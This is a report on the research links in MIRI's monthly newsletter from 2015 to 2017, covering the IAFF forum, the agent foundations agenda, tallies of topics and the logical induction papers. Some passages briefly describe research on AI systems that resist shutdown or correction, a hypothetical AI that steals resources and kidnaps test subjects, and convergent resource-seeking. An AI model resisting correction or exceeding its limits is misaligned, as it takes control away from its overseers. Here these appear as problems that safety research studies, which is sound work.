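# The "Research updates" lists in MIRI's monthly newsletter, 2015 to 2017

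## What the lists were and where their entries came from

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California, founded in 2000 by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins. In the mid-2010s it worked mainly on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems, including ones much smarter than people, that pursue the goals their makers intend. Each month it sent its supporters a newsletter about its research, staff, funding and events. The "Research updates" section was a short list of links to papers, blog posts and forum posts. Between 2015 and 2017 these lists grew into a month-by-month index of what MIRI's researchers and their collaborators made public.

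Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, was already using the heading in *MIRI's November Newsletter* of 2014, above "News Updates" and "Other Updates". He signed his last issue in June 2015. In its opening letter, which survives in MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers*, he announced his move to the charity evaluator GiveWell and named the research fellow Nate Soares as the next director. A month later, in *July 2015 Newsletter*, Bensinger (2015) introduced himself as "MIRI's Outreach Coordinator" and promised to keep readers up to date. So from July 2015 the person who compiled the lists worked in outreach, which may explain why some of the items only loosely count as research.

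### One issue, line by line

The January 2016 issue, posted on 3 January (MIRI, 2016), has a research list of three lines: a paper, an "analysis", and five posts under the label "New at IAFF". The Future of Life Institute (2016), a nonprofit that had given MIRI a research grant in 2015, reprinted the issue in full and credited Bensinger with compiling it.

"Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" is about HOL (higher-order logic), a family of proof assistants, which are programs that check mathematical proofs step by step. Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar used a model of HOL inside HOL to show that when the inner copy can prove a certain kind of statement, the statement is true in the outer system (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). They wanted to see how MIRI's theory of self-trusting reasoners would work in real software, and they ran into difficulties the theory had not led them to expect. Fallenstein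 was a research fellow on MIRI's staff. Kumar worked at Cambridge and was a MIRI research associate, a title MIRI also gave to other people employed elsewhere.

This paper had gone through the most formal scrutiny of anything on the January list, since a specialist conference on theorem proving had accepted it and Springer had published it in the proceedings. It was also the oldest. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) gives the conference dates as 24 to 27 August 2015. MIRI announced the paper on its blog on 4 December, and the newsletter listed it in January, more than four months after the conference. The reviews that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, collected, one external and two internal, came later still. The lag was not unusual. MIRI noted in its review of 2015 that some of that year's papers rested on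 research from 2014 or earlier, and that some of the year's results came out only in 2016 or were still unpublished. The lists are therefore a poor guide to when the research was done, though a reasonable one to when MIRI announced it.

The "analysis" is an essay by MIRI's new director. In *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, Soares (2016) compares developing AI to flying a rocket to the Moon. Safety engineering keeps the rocket from exploding, target selection determines where it should land, and alignment theory provides the mathematics for getting it there. In this comparison, MIRI was still asking how fast to fire a cannonball so that it would orbit a perfectly round Earth with no atmosphere. The essay contains no theorem or experiment, and its review was informal. In MIRI's copy, Soares thanks a few people, including Bensinger, for going over the content. The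 essay reads as a case for MIRI's priorities and could as easily have been listed under "General updates", where Andrew Critch's piece on the need to scale MIRI's methods appeared in the same issue.

The five forum posts are harder to classify because the newsletter gave only their titles. One title is a question about why anybody needs value learning, the study of how a machine could learn what people want. Two others describe results about probability distributions that refer to themselves. "Strict Dominance for the Modified Demski Prior" and "Concise Open Problem in Logical Uncertainty" both concern assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

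None of these had been refereed, but claims connected with two of them were corrected on the forum. *Strict Dominance for the Modified Demski Prior* concerns a prior, here a starting assignment of probabilities to mathematical statements, adapted from a proposal by Abram Demski. Its author had earlier argued on the forum that this prior had a serious flaw, but conceded in *Modified Demski Prior Problem Revision* that the argument "does not work as stated" because it confused two ways of learning from evidence. *Strict Dominance* then works out more fully what the prior does achieve, and a further edit at the top of the post narrows the claim again. The "Concise Open Problem" was a question put to readers. *Another Concise Open Problem*, apparently its sequel, begins by reporting that Janos Kramer had disproved the conjecture in the previous one. This is a healthy way to do mathematics in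 public, but it means that at least one of the five entries in the January list was not a finding.

Organisational news followed the research updates. The winter fundraiser had brought in $351,411 from 176 donors, MIRI had moved to a larger office, and staff had attended NIPS, the main machine learning conference. "News and links" covered the rest of the field, including the founding of OpenAI and a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on learning the preferences of people who are ignorant and inconsistent. That subject clearly falls within MIRI's research agenda, so the paper's place under "News and links" suggests that a research update needed a connection with MIRI as well as a relevant topic.

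The Future of Life Institute had awarded MIRI $49,310 to fund AI Impacts, a project on the likely course and consequences of advanced AI. AI Impacts' output often appeared in the research lists under its own label. One issue that the Future of Life Institute reprinted has the entry "New at AI Impacts: Global Computing Capacity", and later entries covered surveys of when machine learning researchers expected particular tasks to be automated. Bensinger's July 2015 issue called this data-based forecasting "strategy research", and Soares's essay also separates strategy research from alignment theory, so by MIRI's own classification these entries were not alignment mathematics.

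The lists also included administrative items. An existing paper, "The Value Learning Problem", appears in the same issue as the computing-capacity entry because a symposium had accepted a revised version. The Future of Life Institute's *MIRI May 2016 Newsletter* (2016) lists the paper again because MIRI had decided to present it at a different event, so anyone who counts entries will count it twice.

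### The forum behind "New at IAFF"

IAFF was the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a website for technical posts that MIRI helped to build. Fallenstein introduced it in late 2014 in *Welcome!*, before it had a name. Anyone could read it, but only invited people could post or comment. Until then, much of the discussion had taken place on LessWrong, a group blog about rationality where this sort of research was never entirely on topic. *New forum for MIRI research*, the announcement to LessWrong's readers, says that academics whom MIRI sent to LessWrong had wondered why people were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter on the same site as decision theory.

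Another of Fallenstein's reasons was that MIRI had a backlog of results it had not written up. The mathematics was not especially hard to write down, but a stand-alone report would have needed a lot of motivation and context. Forum readers already shared the background assumptions, so an author could leave all that out. The newsletter then listed the titles of those posts for a much wider audience that had none of the background, which explains much of why its lists were hard to understand.

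The forum launched publicly on 18 March 2015. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) says the site had been "privately active for several months", which must mean that only posting was private, since outsiders could read it all along. The posts it recommends include several by Fallenstein and Soares and work by Vladimir Slepnev, a Google employee who had attended a MIRI workshop. In the welcome post for the launch, *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015), Patrick LaVictoire of MIRI writes that many of the early users came from a closed email group on decision theory and from LessWrong.

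Members could post directly. A non-member with a Facebook login could submit a link to work posted elsewhere, which only members could see until two of them "Liked" it and made it public. A person who had submitted a few good pieces of original work could expect full posting rights. The forum therefore vetted people more than posts, and any checking of an individual argument came afterwards, in comments and follow-ups like the ones about Demski's prior.

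The forum was the main public record for some research. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) describes the research associate Vanessa Kosoy's "optimal estimators" framework as a large body of work on logical uncertainty, not yet officially published but mostly available on IAFF. An account of MIRI's research that excluded forum posts because they lacked peer review would omit work of that size.

The forum also had rules about subject matter, which LessWrong users argued about on the day they learned of them. The first wording ruled out "recent advances in artificial intelligence and machine learning". One commenter objected that safety research would not arise separately from practical AI work, and gave the example of a recommendation engine that shows whisky advertisements to alcoholics. Finding a way to make such a system respect its creators' values, the commenter argued, would do immediate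 good and also teach theorists something. The commenter also doubted that real AI systems would resemble the idealised, infinitely powerful reasoners that MIRI studied. A participant who was doing work for MIRI alongside a master's degree in AI replied that the problem is easier with unlimited computing power, and that it is hard to say much about the realistic version before making progress on the easier one. The rule changed slightly in response. "General advances" in machine learning stayed off topic unless they applied directly to MIRI's problems, but a post on whether deep learning systems can learn human values would have been welcome.

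A tally of forum posts by subject therefore partly measures what the moderators allowed. Machine learning was scarce among the early entries because of policy, regardless of the researchers' private interests.

### The agenda that defined the topics

The forum's list of welcome subjects came from MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wrote it as the overview of a set of technical papers that MIRI prepared for a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. They chose problems that looked tractable, that few others were studying, that were particularly relevant to alignment, and that people could not safely leave to an AI system. They left out program verification, which matters a great deal for reliable software, because an active community already worked on it. They sorted the chosen problems into three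 groups.

The largest group, highly reliable agent designs, concerns systems that dependably pursue whatever goal they have. One of its problems is logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that one has not had time to prove or refute. Someone with the complete plans of a Rube Goldberg machine may still not know which of two chutes the ball will leave by, because tracing the mechanism takes too long. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of every hypothesis.

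Decision theory, in the same group, studies which action a rational agent should choose. The agenda focuses mostly on agents that others can predict or copy. An example is an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. An agent using ordinary causal reasoning treats its copy's move as fixed and therefore betrays, even though the two are bound to make the same move.

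Vingean reflection, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, is the problem of how an agent can justifiably trust a successor whose reasoning it cannot follow in detail. An AI system building a smarter version of itself cannot check in advance everything the new version would do, because if it could, the new version would not be smarter. The group's remaining topic, realistic world-models, deals with agents that are physically part of the world they are learning about.

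The second group, error tolerance, is about systems that let people correct them after a design mistake. The standard toy case is a shutdown button. The system should switch off when someone presses the button, and should have no motive to prevent or cause the press. The third group, value specification, is about getting the right goals into the system. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer that steals resources and kidnaps test subjects, because its designers failed to write "without doing anything bad" into the goal.

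Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that decision theory and logical uncertainty sound to some people like general AI theory with no special bearing on safety. Soares answers this more fully in his Moon essay. The best available theories of rational agents described reasoners with unlimited powers of deduction, which no real machine will have, so nobody could use those theories to justify confidence in a real design. Nobody at MIRI was picturing a particular machine that fails catastrophically because it handles logical uncertainty badly. The argument is a coherent reason to begin with logic, but it does not establish that the resulting theory would ever be relevant to the systems people actually built, and the LessWrong critic's objection on that point stood. In 2016 MIRI itself added a second agenda closer to machine learning.

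### After 2017

MIRI's newsletter kept the list format after IAFF was superseded. In October 2017 MIRI replaced the label "New at IAFF" with "New research write-ups and discussions", which it used again in November before returning to the old label in December. The January 2018 list introduced several forum posts by Kosoy and Alex Mennen as winners of the first AI Alignment Prize. By then, a successor to IAFF was on the way. According to the EA Forum's entry *AI Alignment Forum*, the new site's developers announced a test version on 10 July 2018 and officially launched the site on 29 October, and it superseded IAFF.

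A month after that launch, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default, which left later newsletters with much less to list. The newsletter stopped after July 2022 and resumed in April 2024. In 2023, MIRI began to put policy and public communication ahead of research, with the aim of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argued for such a halt in a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

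## Which problems the lists covered, month by month

Enough of the lists survives to sort most of their entries from September 2015 onward by subject. Some pages on MIRI's site have lost every entry that was only a link, leaving nothing under the heading "Research updates". The Future of Life Institute's reprints often include the missing entries, as do the index pages of MIRI's blog, which preserve the opening lines of each issue.

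The count excludes the first half of 2015. The June issue's research entries are missing, but MIRI's other blog posts from that spring tended to cover decision theory and self-reference. In them, MIRI announced two papers for the AGI-15 conference on general AI and reported on a Cambridge conference about agents that predict their own choices.

### The counting rule

Each new paper or forum post counts once, under the problem in MIRI's agent foundations agenda that it fits best. If a title fits two problems, the last column of the table flags it and gives the other problem in brackets. The sorting involves judgement, so another reader would put a few entries under different problems.

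The count excludes essays, talks and AI Impacts' output. It also excludes a paper by Marcus Hutter's research group that the Future of Life Institute's reprint of the June 2016 issue describes as based on results from a MIRIx workshop. Each paper counts only the first time it appears. "Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test" counts for October 2015, but not for June 2016, when a conference accepted it, or August, when Evan Lloyd presented it there. The count includes "Logical Induction" and "Cheating Death in Damascus", although MIRI announced them in an issue's opening letter and not in the list.

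| Issue | New papers | IAFF posts | Main problem | Titles that span two problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul 2015 | incomplete | incomplete | – | – |
| Aug 2015 | incomplete | incomplete | – | – |
| Sep 2015 | 0 | 2 | Logical uncertainty (2 of 2) | – |
| Oct 2015 | 1 | 2 | Logical uncertainty, decision theory, error tolerance (1 each) | – |
| Nov 2015 | 1 | 1 | Logical uncertainty (1 of 2) | – |
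| Dec 2015 | 2 | 4 | Decision theory, error tolerance (2 each of 6) | "A Limit-Computable, Self-Reflective Distribution" (Vingean reflection); "Reflective Oracles and Superrationality" (world-models) |
| Jan 2016 | 1 | 5 | Logical uncertainty (4 of 6) | "Reflective Probability Distributions" and "Existence of Distributions" (both Vingean reflection) |
| Feb 2016 | 0 | 3 | Logical uncertainty (2 of 3) | – |
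| Mar 2016 | 1 | 4 | Value specification (2 of 5) | "Act-Based and Goal-Directed Systems" (error tolerance) |
| Apr 2016 | 1 | 2 | Decision theory, error tolerance, value specification (1 each) | "Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem" (Vingean reflection) |
| May 2016 | 2 | 3 | Logical uncertainty (3 of 5) | "Games for Factoring Out Variables" (value specification) |
| Jun 2016 | 1 | 2 | Error tolerance (2 of 3) | – |
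| Jul 2016 | 1 | 0 | Decision theory (1 of 1) | "Grain of Truth" (world-models) |
| Aug 2016 | 1 | 0 | Machine learning agenda (1 of 1) | – |
| Sep 2016 | 0 | 2 | Machine learning agenda, value specification (1 each) | – |
| Oct 2016 | 1 | 4 | Logical uncertainty (5 of 5) | "Universal Inductors" (decision theory); "Logical Inductors That Trust Their Limits" (Vingean reflection) |
| Nov 2016 | 0 | 3 | Logical uncertainty (2 of 3) | – |
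| Dec 2016 | incomplete | incomplete | – | – |
| Jan 2017 | incomplete | incomplete | – | – |
| Feb 2017 | 1 | 2 | Value specification (2 of 3) | "Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning" and "Thin Logical Priors" (both decision theory) |
| Mar 2017 (end of list missing) | 0 | 3 | Decision theory (2 of 3) | "Making Induction Benign" (world-models) |
| Apr 2017 | 1 | 1 | Decision theory (2 of 2) | – |
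| May 2017 | 0 | 3 | Decision theory (3 of 3) | "Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory" (logical uncertainty) |
| Jun 2017 (end of list missing) | 0 | 3 | Decision theory (2 of 3) | "Cooperative Oracles" (world-models); "Logically Updateless Decisions" (logical uncertainty) |
| Jul 2017 | 0 | 2 | Decision theory (2 of 2) | "Stratified Pareto Optima" (world-models) |
| Aug 2017 (incomplete) | 0 | at least 2 | Decision theory, value specification (1 each) | – |
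| Sep 2017 | 1 | 5 | Decision theory, value specification (2 each of 6) | "Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse" (error tolerance); "Density Zero Exploration" (logical uncertainty); "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework" (value specification) |
| Oct 2017 | 0 | 2 | Decision theory (2 of 2) | – |
| Nov 2017 | incomplete | incomplete | – | – |
| Dec 2017 | incomplete | incomplete | – | – |

The two entries in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) count as forum posts despite that month's change of label. Added up by half-year, the 24 usable issues give 16 papers and 60 posts:

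| | Jul–Dec 2015 | Jan–Jun 2016 | Jul–Dec 2016 | Jan–Jun 2017 | Jul–Dec 2017 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable issues | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 24 |
| Papers | 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 16 |
| IAFF posts | 9 | 19 | 9 | 12 | 11 | 60 |
| **Papers and posts** | **13** | **25** | **12** | **14** | **12** | **76** |
| Logical uncertainty | 5 | 11 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 23 |
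| Vingean reflection | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Value specification | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Machine learning agenda in general | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Other | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

### From logical uncertainty to decision theory

With some qualifications, logical uncertainty was the most common problem in these lists until late 2016 and decision theory was the most common in 2017, based on half-year totals.

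Logical uncertainty accounts for 23 of the 50 entries from September 2015 to November 2016, more than any other problem. Decision theory accounts for seven. The logical uncertainty entries were unevenly spread, and it was the leading agenda problem in only seven of the 15 issues. It had no new entries in April 2016, one post in June, and none from July through September. All seven of its entries in the second half of 2016 appeared in October and November, after "Logical Induction" was released.

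Decision theory's lead in 2017 is firmer, with 16 of 26 entries. Five of the 16 are flagged titles, three of them shared with logical uncertainty. If all five were counted under their other problem, decision theory would still have 11 entries, and every other problem would have at most six. The change came sometime between the November 2016 and March 2017 issues. The December and January lists, which would best show how it happened, are among those lost.

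The move from logical uncertainty to decision theory was also a smaller change of subject than the totals suggest. In MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017), Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, writes that the researchers had begun applying logical inductors, their new tool for logical uncertainty, to decision-theoretic problems during 2016. "Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory", listed in May 2017, continues that work.

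Vingean reflection has one entry, the January 2016 paper on HOL, and no title in the count contains the words "Vingean reflection". A generous count would be six, adding the three posts on self-referential probability distributions, the post on logical inductors that trust their limits, and Andrew Critch's paper on Löb's theorem for agents with limited computing power. Even six is few for a problem on which MIRI was spending money and time. In spring 2016 it advertised a full-time job, described on Bensinger's page of the MIRI blog, developing theorem provers that could reason about themselves. The Future of Life Institute's reprint of the May issue reports a workshop on the closely related subjects of type theory and formal verification. No later entry in the count clearly comes from the job or the workshop.

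New papers also became rarer, with ten listed in the ten usable issues up to June 2016 and six in the 14 after that. But a short list did not always mean MIRI had made little progress. The lists were emptiest in July and August 2016, when they had no forum posts. In August, according to the Future of Life Institute's reprint, MIRI promised to announce "a breakthrough in logical uncertainty" within the month. This was logical induction, the biggest result of the period.

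### Work on values and on tolerating errors

Error tolerance and value specification together have 20 entries, although neither is at the top in most months. These entries are also the easiest to connect to AI systems that people might build.

Quantilizers appear in three entries. They are Jessica Taylor's proposal for software agents that do not optimise too hard. Such an agent ranks the actions it might ordinarily take and picks at random from the best few per cent, which makes it less likely to choose an extreme action that scores well only because of a mistake in its goal. MIRI described the December 2015 paper as "an error-tolerant framework for software agents".

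"Safely Interruptible Agents", by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI, was new in June 2016. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016*, the paper offers a way to interrupt certain reinforcement learning agents (systems that learn from rewards) repeatedly without their learning from the interruptions. The institute counted more than a hundred media articles that mentioned the paper.

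The September 2017 paper disputes a hopeful result from a group at Berkeley. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had modelled a robot and a human as players of a game, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which both gain when the human's goals are met but only the human knows those goals at the start. Their "Off-Switch Game" closely tied a machine's willingness to accept correction to its uncertainty about its goal. Bensinger (2016) listed it under "News and links" in *MIRI December 2016 Newsletter*. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, grants that a system learning human values has a reason to obey a shutdown command, provided the command gives it information about which actions are valuable. But that reason can disappear if the designers have made a mistake in the system's model, which is when correction is most useful. According to MIRI's announcement,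 Carey gives four scenarios that together violate the four conditions for correctability that Soares and colleagues had set out in 2015.

The lists included work on values. Kaj Sotala's "Defining Human Values for Value Learners" (March 2016) is about what a machine that learns human values should take those values to be. Critch's "Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning" (February 2017) is about how far a system that acts for several parties at once should shift its priorities between them over time.

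*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, is listed under "Other" because it supports the case for all of this work rather than belonging to one problem. Steve Omohundro had argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would by default seek resources and computing power, and that this could do harm even if their final goals were harmless. Benson-Tilsen and Soares found his argument compelling but mainly philosophical, and set out to model it formally.

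### What became of the machine learning agenda

In May 2016 MIRI announced a research programme focused on machine learning. Half of MIRI's team would look for ways "to specify goals and guard against errors" in advanced systems inspired by neural networks. In the August issue, MIRI listed the programme's founding paper, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", and repeated that half its researchers would work on this agenda and the other half on agent foundations.

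The paper's topics broadly concern either giving a system the right objective or limiting the harm when the objective is slightly wrong. These two groups match the older agenda's headings of value specification and error tolerance. The Future of Life Institute's *MIRI September 2016 Newsletter* (2016) mentions a workshop to which MIRI took three of the topics. "Generalizable environmental goals" are goals about the state of the world itself rather than what a system's sensors report. An impact measure would let designers penalise large side effects. "Mild optimization" means pursuing a goal without pushing it to extremes, and quantilizers are an early attempt at it.

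The share of entries on error tolerance and value specification did not rise after the announced change, although it should have if half the team had moved to these subjects and published at the usual rate. The two subjects account for 12 of the 38 entries before July 2016 and eight of the 38 after. Adding the three entries about the machine learning agenda in general (the founding paper, a post on modelling advanced systems as reinforcement learners, and Taylor's post on the agenda) brings the later figure to 11.

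The lists are an imperfect measure of effort, and there are signs that MIRI was making a real one. Besides the workshop in September, MIRI ran a second one on machine learning, reported in the Future of Life Institute's *MIRI's November 2016 Newsletter* (2016), and another in early April 2017. It also hired Ryan Carey, a data scientist, for the machine learning team. Participants in the 2016 summer colloquium, which MIRI ran with the Future of Humanity Institute, built test environments for AI safety in OpenAI's reinforcement learning software. The Future of Life Institute's reprint of the July 2016 issue lists those environments, but the count excludes them because they are neither papers nor forum posts.

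Writing was also a bottleneck. The *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, from October 2016, lists technical writing as one of MIRI's main constraints and says of one topic that public output "lags behind our private research". That could explain a slow first few months, but it is a weaker explanation for the summer of 2017, a year after the announcement.

On 4 July 2017 MIRI announced changes to the research team, and MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, who both co-wrote the founding paper, had left. Marcello Herreshoff, Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski had joined as full-time researchers. Bensinger wrote that MIRI's research priorities had "shifted somewhat", which looks like an understatement given that year's lists. In the September issue, MIRI (2017) listed Carey's paper on CIRL and reported Carey's departure to work with Owain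 Evans at the Future of Humanity Institute.

The departures cannot explain the whole pattern, because decision theory was already ahead in March. The April issue also reported a weekend workshop on agent foundations, and the May issue mentioned a strategy update that discussed changes in research priorities. The machine learning agenda had added little to the lists while its team was still in place, and the departure of three of its researchers within a few months made a recovery unlikely.

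### MIRI's own grades

In its annual reviews, MIRI also compared the progress it had predicted on each problem with the progress it thought it had made. According to *2016 in review*, MIRI predicted "modest" progress on decision theory for both 2015 and 2016, and judged the result "modest" both times.

Decision theory's share of the entries fell from three of 13 in the last four months of 2015 to four of 37 in 2016, and one of those four is an index to other decision theory posts. Yet MIRI wrote of a "steady stream of interesting results" on logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if a fixed computation had a different output.

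Part of the gap arises because MIRI's review counts work on universal inductors as decision theory, while this report counts the October 2016 post of that name under logical uncertainty. Another part is probably due to delay, since MIRI held a decision theory workshop for long-time collaborators and staff in September 2016, and the rush of decision theory posts began the following spring. Still, MIRI was grading its own work on a coarse scale, and "modest" is a safe grade to predict, so two correct predictions of it are weak evidence that the work was going to plan.

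For logical uncertainty, the count and the review show the same direction but differ on the scale. MIRI called Scott Garrabrant's logical inductors its biggest news of 2016, but "Logical Induction" counts as one entry, the same as "The Set of Logical Inductors Is Not Convex". According to the review, MIRI's other main work on logical uncertainty that year was Vanessa Kosoy's optimal estimators, but only one title on the 2016 lists, "Time Hierarchy Theorems for Distributional Estimation Problems", clearly draws on them. MIRI also spent part of 2016 writing up a backlog of existing results, according to the review, so some of that year's entries mainly write up earlier results.

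The *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity*, an outside survey of AI safety groups from the end of 2016, instead assessed how much each paper contributed to particular issues and whether researchers with no interest in safety would probably have written it anyway. By that standard, a single paper like "Logical Induction" could count for more than a year of forum posts.

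## Logical uncertainty, from the Benford test to logical induction

Logical induction, the breakthrough MIRI promised in August 2016, followed about a year of papers on logical uncertainty. Scott Garrabrant is the first author of all four papers described here.

### October 2015: a digit nobody can compute

One sequence of powers of 3 begins with 3 to the power 3, which is 27, and continues with 3 to the power 27, about 7.6 trillion. The next number is a tower of exponents, all 3s, about 7.6 trillion levels high, and the sequence grows even faster after that. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) think it unlikely that anybody will ever know the first digit of the third number.

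Even so, one can assign a sensible probability to the first digit being a 1. A number begins with 1 when the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm lies between 0 and log10(2), which is about 0.301. The logarithms of successive powers of 3 increase in equal steps of about 0.477, and their fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 30.1% of powers of 3 begin with a 1. This is a case of Benford's law, which gives the leading digit d a frequency of log10(1 + 1/d). The claim about any particular number is either true or false, but 0.301 is the best probability to assign for somebody who cannot do the computation and knows no shortcut.

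A program passes the Benford test if, working within a time limit, it assigns probabilities to "the nth number in this sequence begins with a 1" that approach log10(2) as n grows. Hard-coding that value (about 0.301) is enough to pass, so the paper's main target is a generalised test, in which the program must find the right frequency for every sequence of provable or refutable sentences whose truth values look like tosses of a biased coin. Truth values meet that condition if no short, fast program can pick out a subsequence where the share of true sentences strays further from the overall frequency than chance would allow.

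The paper's algorithm passes the Benford test by searching for the right class of comparable sentences. For the Nth sentence, it considers the candidate probabilities 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. It then runs through pairs of short programs, each of which picks out a class of sentences that includes the Nth. Among the earlier sentences that belong to both classes, it counts how many it can prove and how many it can refute. A candidate scores well if some short program picks out a class where the proportion proved, among the sentences proved or refuted, stays close to the candidate no matter which other program narrows the class.

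The result depends on the unproven assumption that the first digits of these giant numbers have no usable pattern. The algorithm also isn't guaranteed to treat related sentences consistently, and it may never settle on a probability for a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute. Garrabrant and colleagues end by asking whether one program could pass the generalised test and also converge to coherent probabilities. Coherent probabilities give every theorem probability 1 and every refutable sentence 0, and they add up correctly across alternatives.

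The test is harder to pass than it looks. A post in a series called *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes the "surprising and insightful" failure of an attempt based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every computable hypothesis and favours simple ones.

### May 2016: two halves of an answer

The May 2016 issue listed one paper about consistency between claims and another about learning frequencies. The first appeared there as "Uniform Coherence" and is now titled "Inductive Coherence".

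*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) starts from the problem that a perfectly coherent reasoner already knows the output of every finite computation. Demski had proposed studying programs whose probabilities become coherent only in the limit. That requirement is too weak, because such a program could give a claim any probability until it found a proof.

Inductive coherence adds requirements for sequences of sentences that a program can write down quickly, even if the proofs are very long. Suppose such a program lists triples of sentences, and exactly one sentence in each triple is provably true. The sum of the probabilities that the reasoner assigns to the nth triple at stage n must approach 1. The probability of a contradiction must also approach 0, and probabilities must converge along any quickly listed sequence in which each sentence provably implies the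 next.

These conditions ensure that the probabilities of any quickly listed sequence of theorems approach 1. If each theorem is put in a triple with two contradictions, the contradictions' share of the total approaches 0, so the theorem's share approaches 1. Garrabrant and colleagues also adapt Demski's method to build an algorithm that meets the conditions.

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) studies a learner that sees the results of small computations and has to predict those of larger ones, with ever longer waits for the answers. The paper shows that long delays can make the usual way of choosing between forecasters, comparing their total errors, useless.

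Their example uses fair coins. Forecasters predict the first coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on, and they learn each result only after making all their predictions about that coin. The penalty is the squared error. A forecaster who always says 50% loses 0.25 each time, or 27.75 over the first three coins' 111 predictions. A gambler who always says 100% heads loses 1 for each prediction about a coin that lands tails. If the third coin lands heads, the gambler has lost at most 11 in total, far less than the sensible forecaster. If the fourth then lands tails, the gambler loses another 1,000 and the sensible forecaster only 250, and the ranking keeps reversing like this forever as more coins are flipped.

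Their algorithm, EvOp, compares forecasters only on a subset of their predictions, chosen so that each is made after the result of the previous one is known. The gambler therefore can't win a thousand bets on one lucky toss. If one of the available forecasters is optimal on some subsequence, EvOp's predictions on that subsequence converge to optimal ones. The paper gives no guarantee when every forecaster is flawed, and it calls its bounds on the time needed "very, very weak".

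Neither paper was enough alone. Inductive coherence fixes the total probability of a set of alternatives but not how to divide it among them. The definition allows a reasoner to give 90% to "this remote digit of π is a 7" and 10% to its negation. Given a suitable forecaster, EvOp could learn to give the 7 the correct 10%, but it treats outcomes as items in a sequence and cannot make its probabilities respect the logical relations between them.

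### The logical induction criterion

MIRI's *October 2016 Newsletter* (2016) opened with *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which derives both kinds of good behaviour from one requirement, stated in terms of a stock market.

Each sentence of a formal language has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day, and the price of a sentence on day n represents the probability the reasoner assigns to it that day. A deductive process runs alongside the market and publishes a growing list of proven sentences. On day n, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers.

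A trader is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. A strategy sets how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, as a continuous function of the prices up to and including that day's. The trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

The value of a trader's holdings depends on which sentences are true, which is mostly not yet known. The definition therefore covers every plausible world. A world is plausible on day n if it assigns true or false to every sentence, obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and makes every sentence proven by that day true. The trader exploits the market if the net value of its holdings, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on each day, has a lower bound but no upper bound, so the trader risks a limited amount for unlimited possible winnings. A market is a logical inductor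 if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

One example in the paper is a trader who understands basic arithmetic and doubts the market's confidence in Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The last two columns assume the deductive process has already proved that 1+1=2.

| Sentence | Price | Trade | Cost | Value if Goldbach is true | Value if Goldbach is false |
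|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1+1=2 | $0.90 | buy 4 | $3.60 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| 1+1≠2 | $0.05 | sell 3 | –$0.15 | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| Goldbach's conjecture | $0.98 | sell 1 | –$0.98 | –$1.00 | $0.00 |
| **Total** | | | **$2.47** | **$3.00** | **$4.00** |

The trader gains at least 53 cents. Before the proof appears, the trader is also down $6.47 in a plausible world where 1+1=2 is false and Goldbach's conjecture is true. A single gain does not count as exploitation, but if the market offered these prices every day, the trader could exploit it by repeating the purchase forever, with limited losses before the proof and unlimited gains after it.

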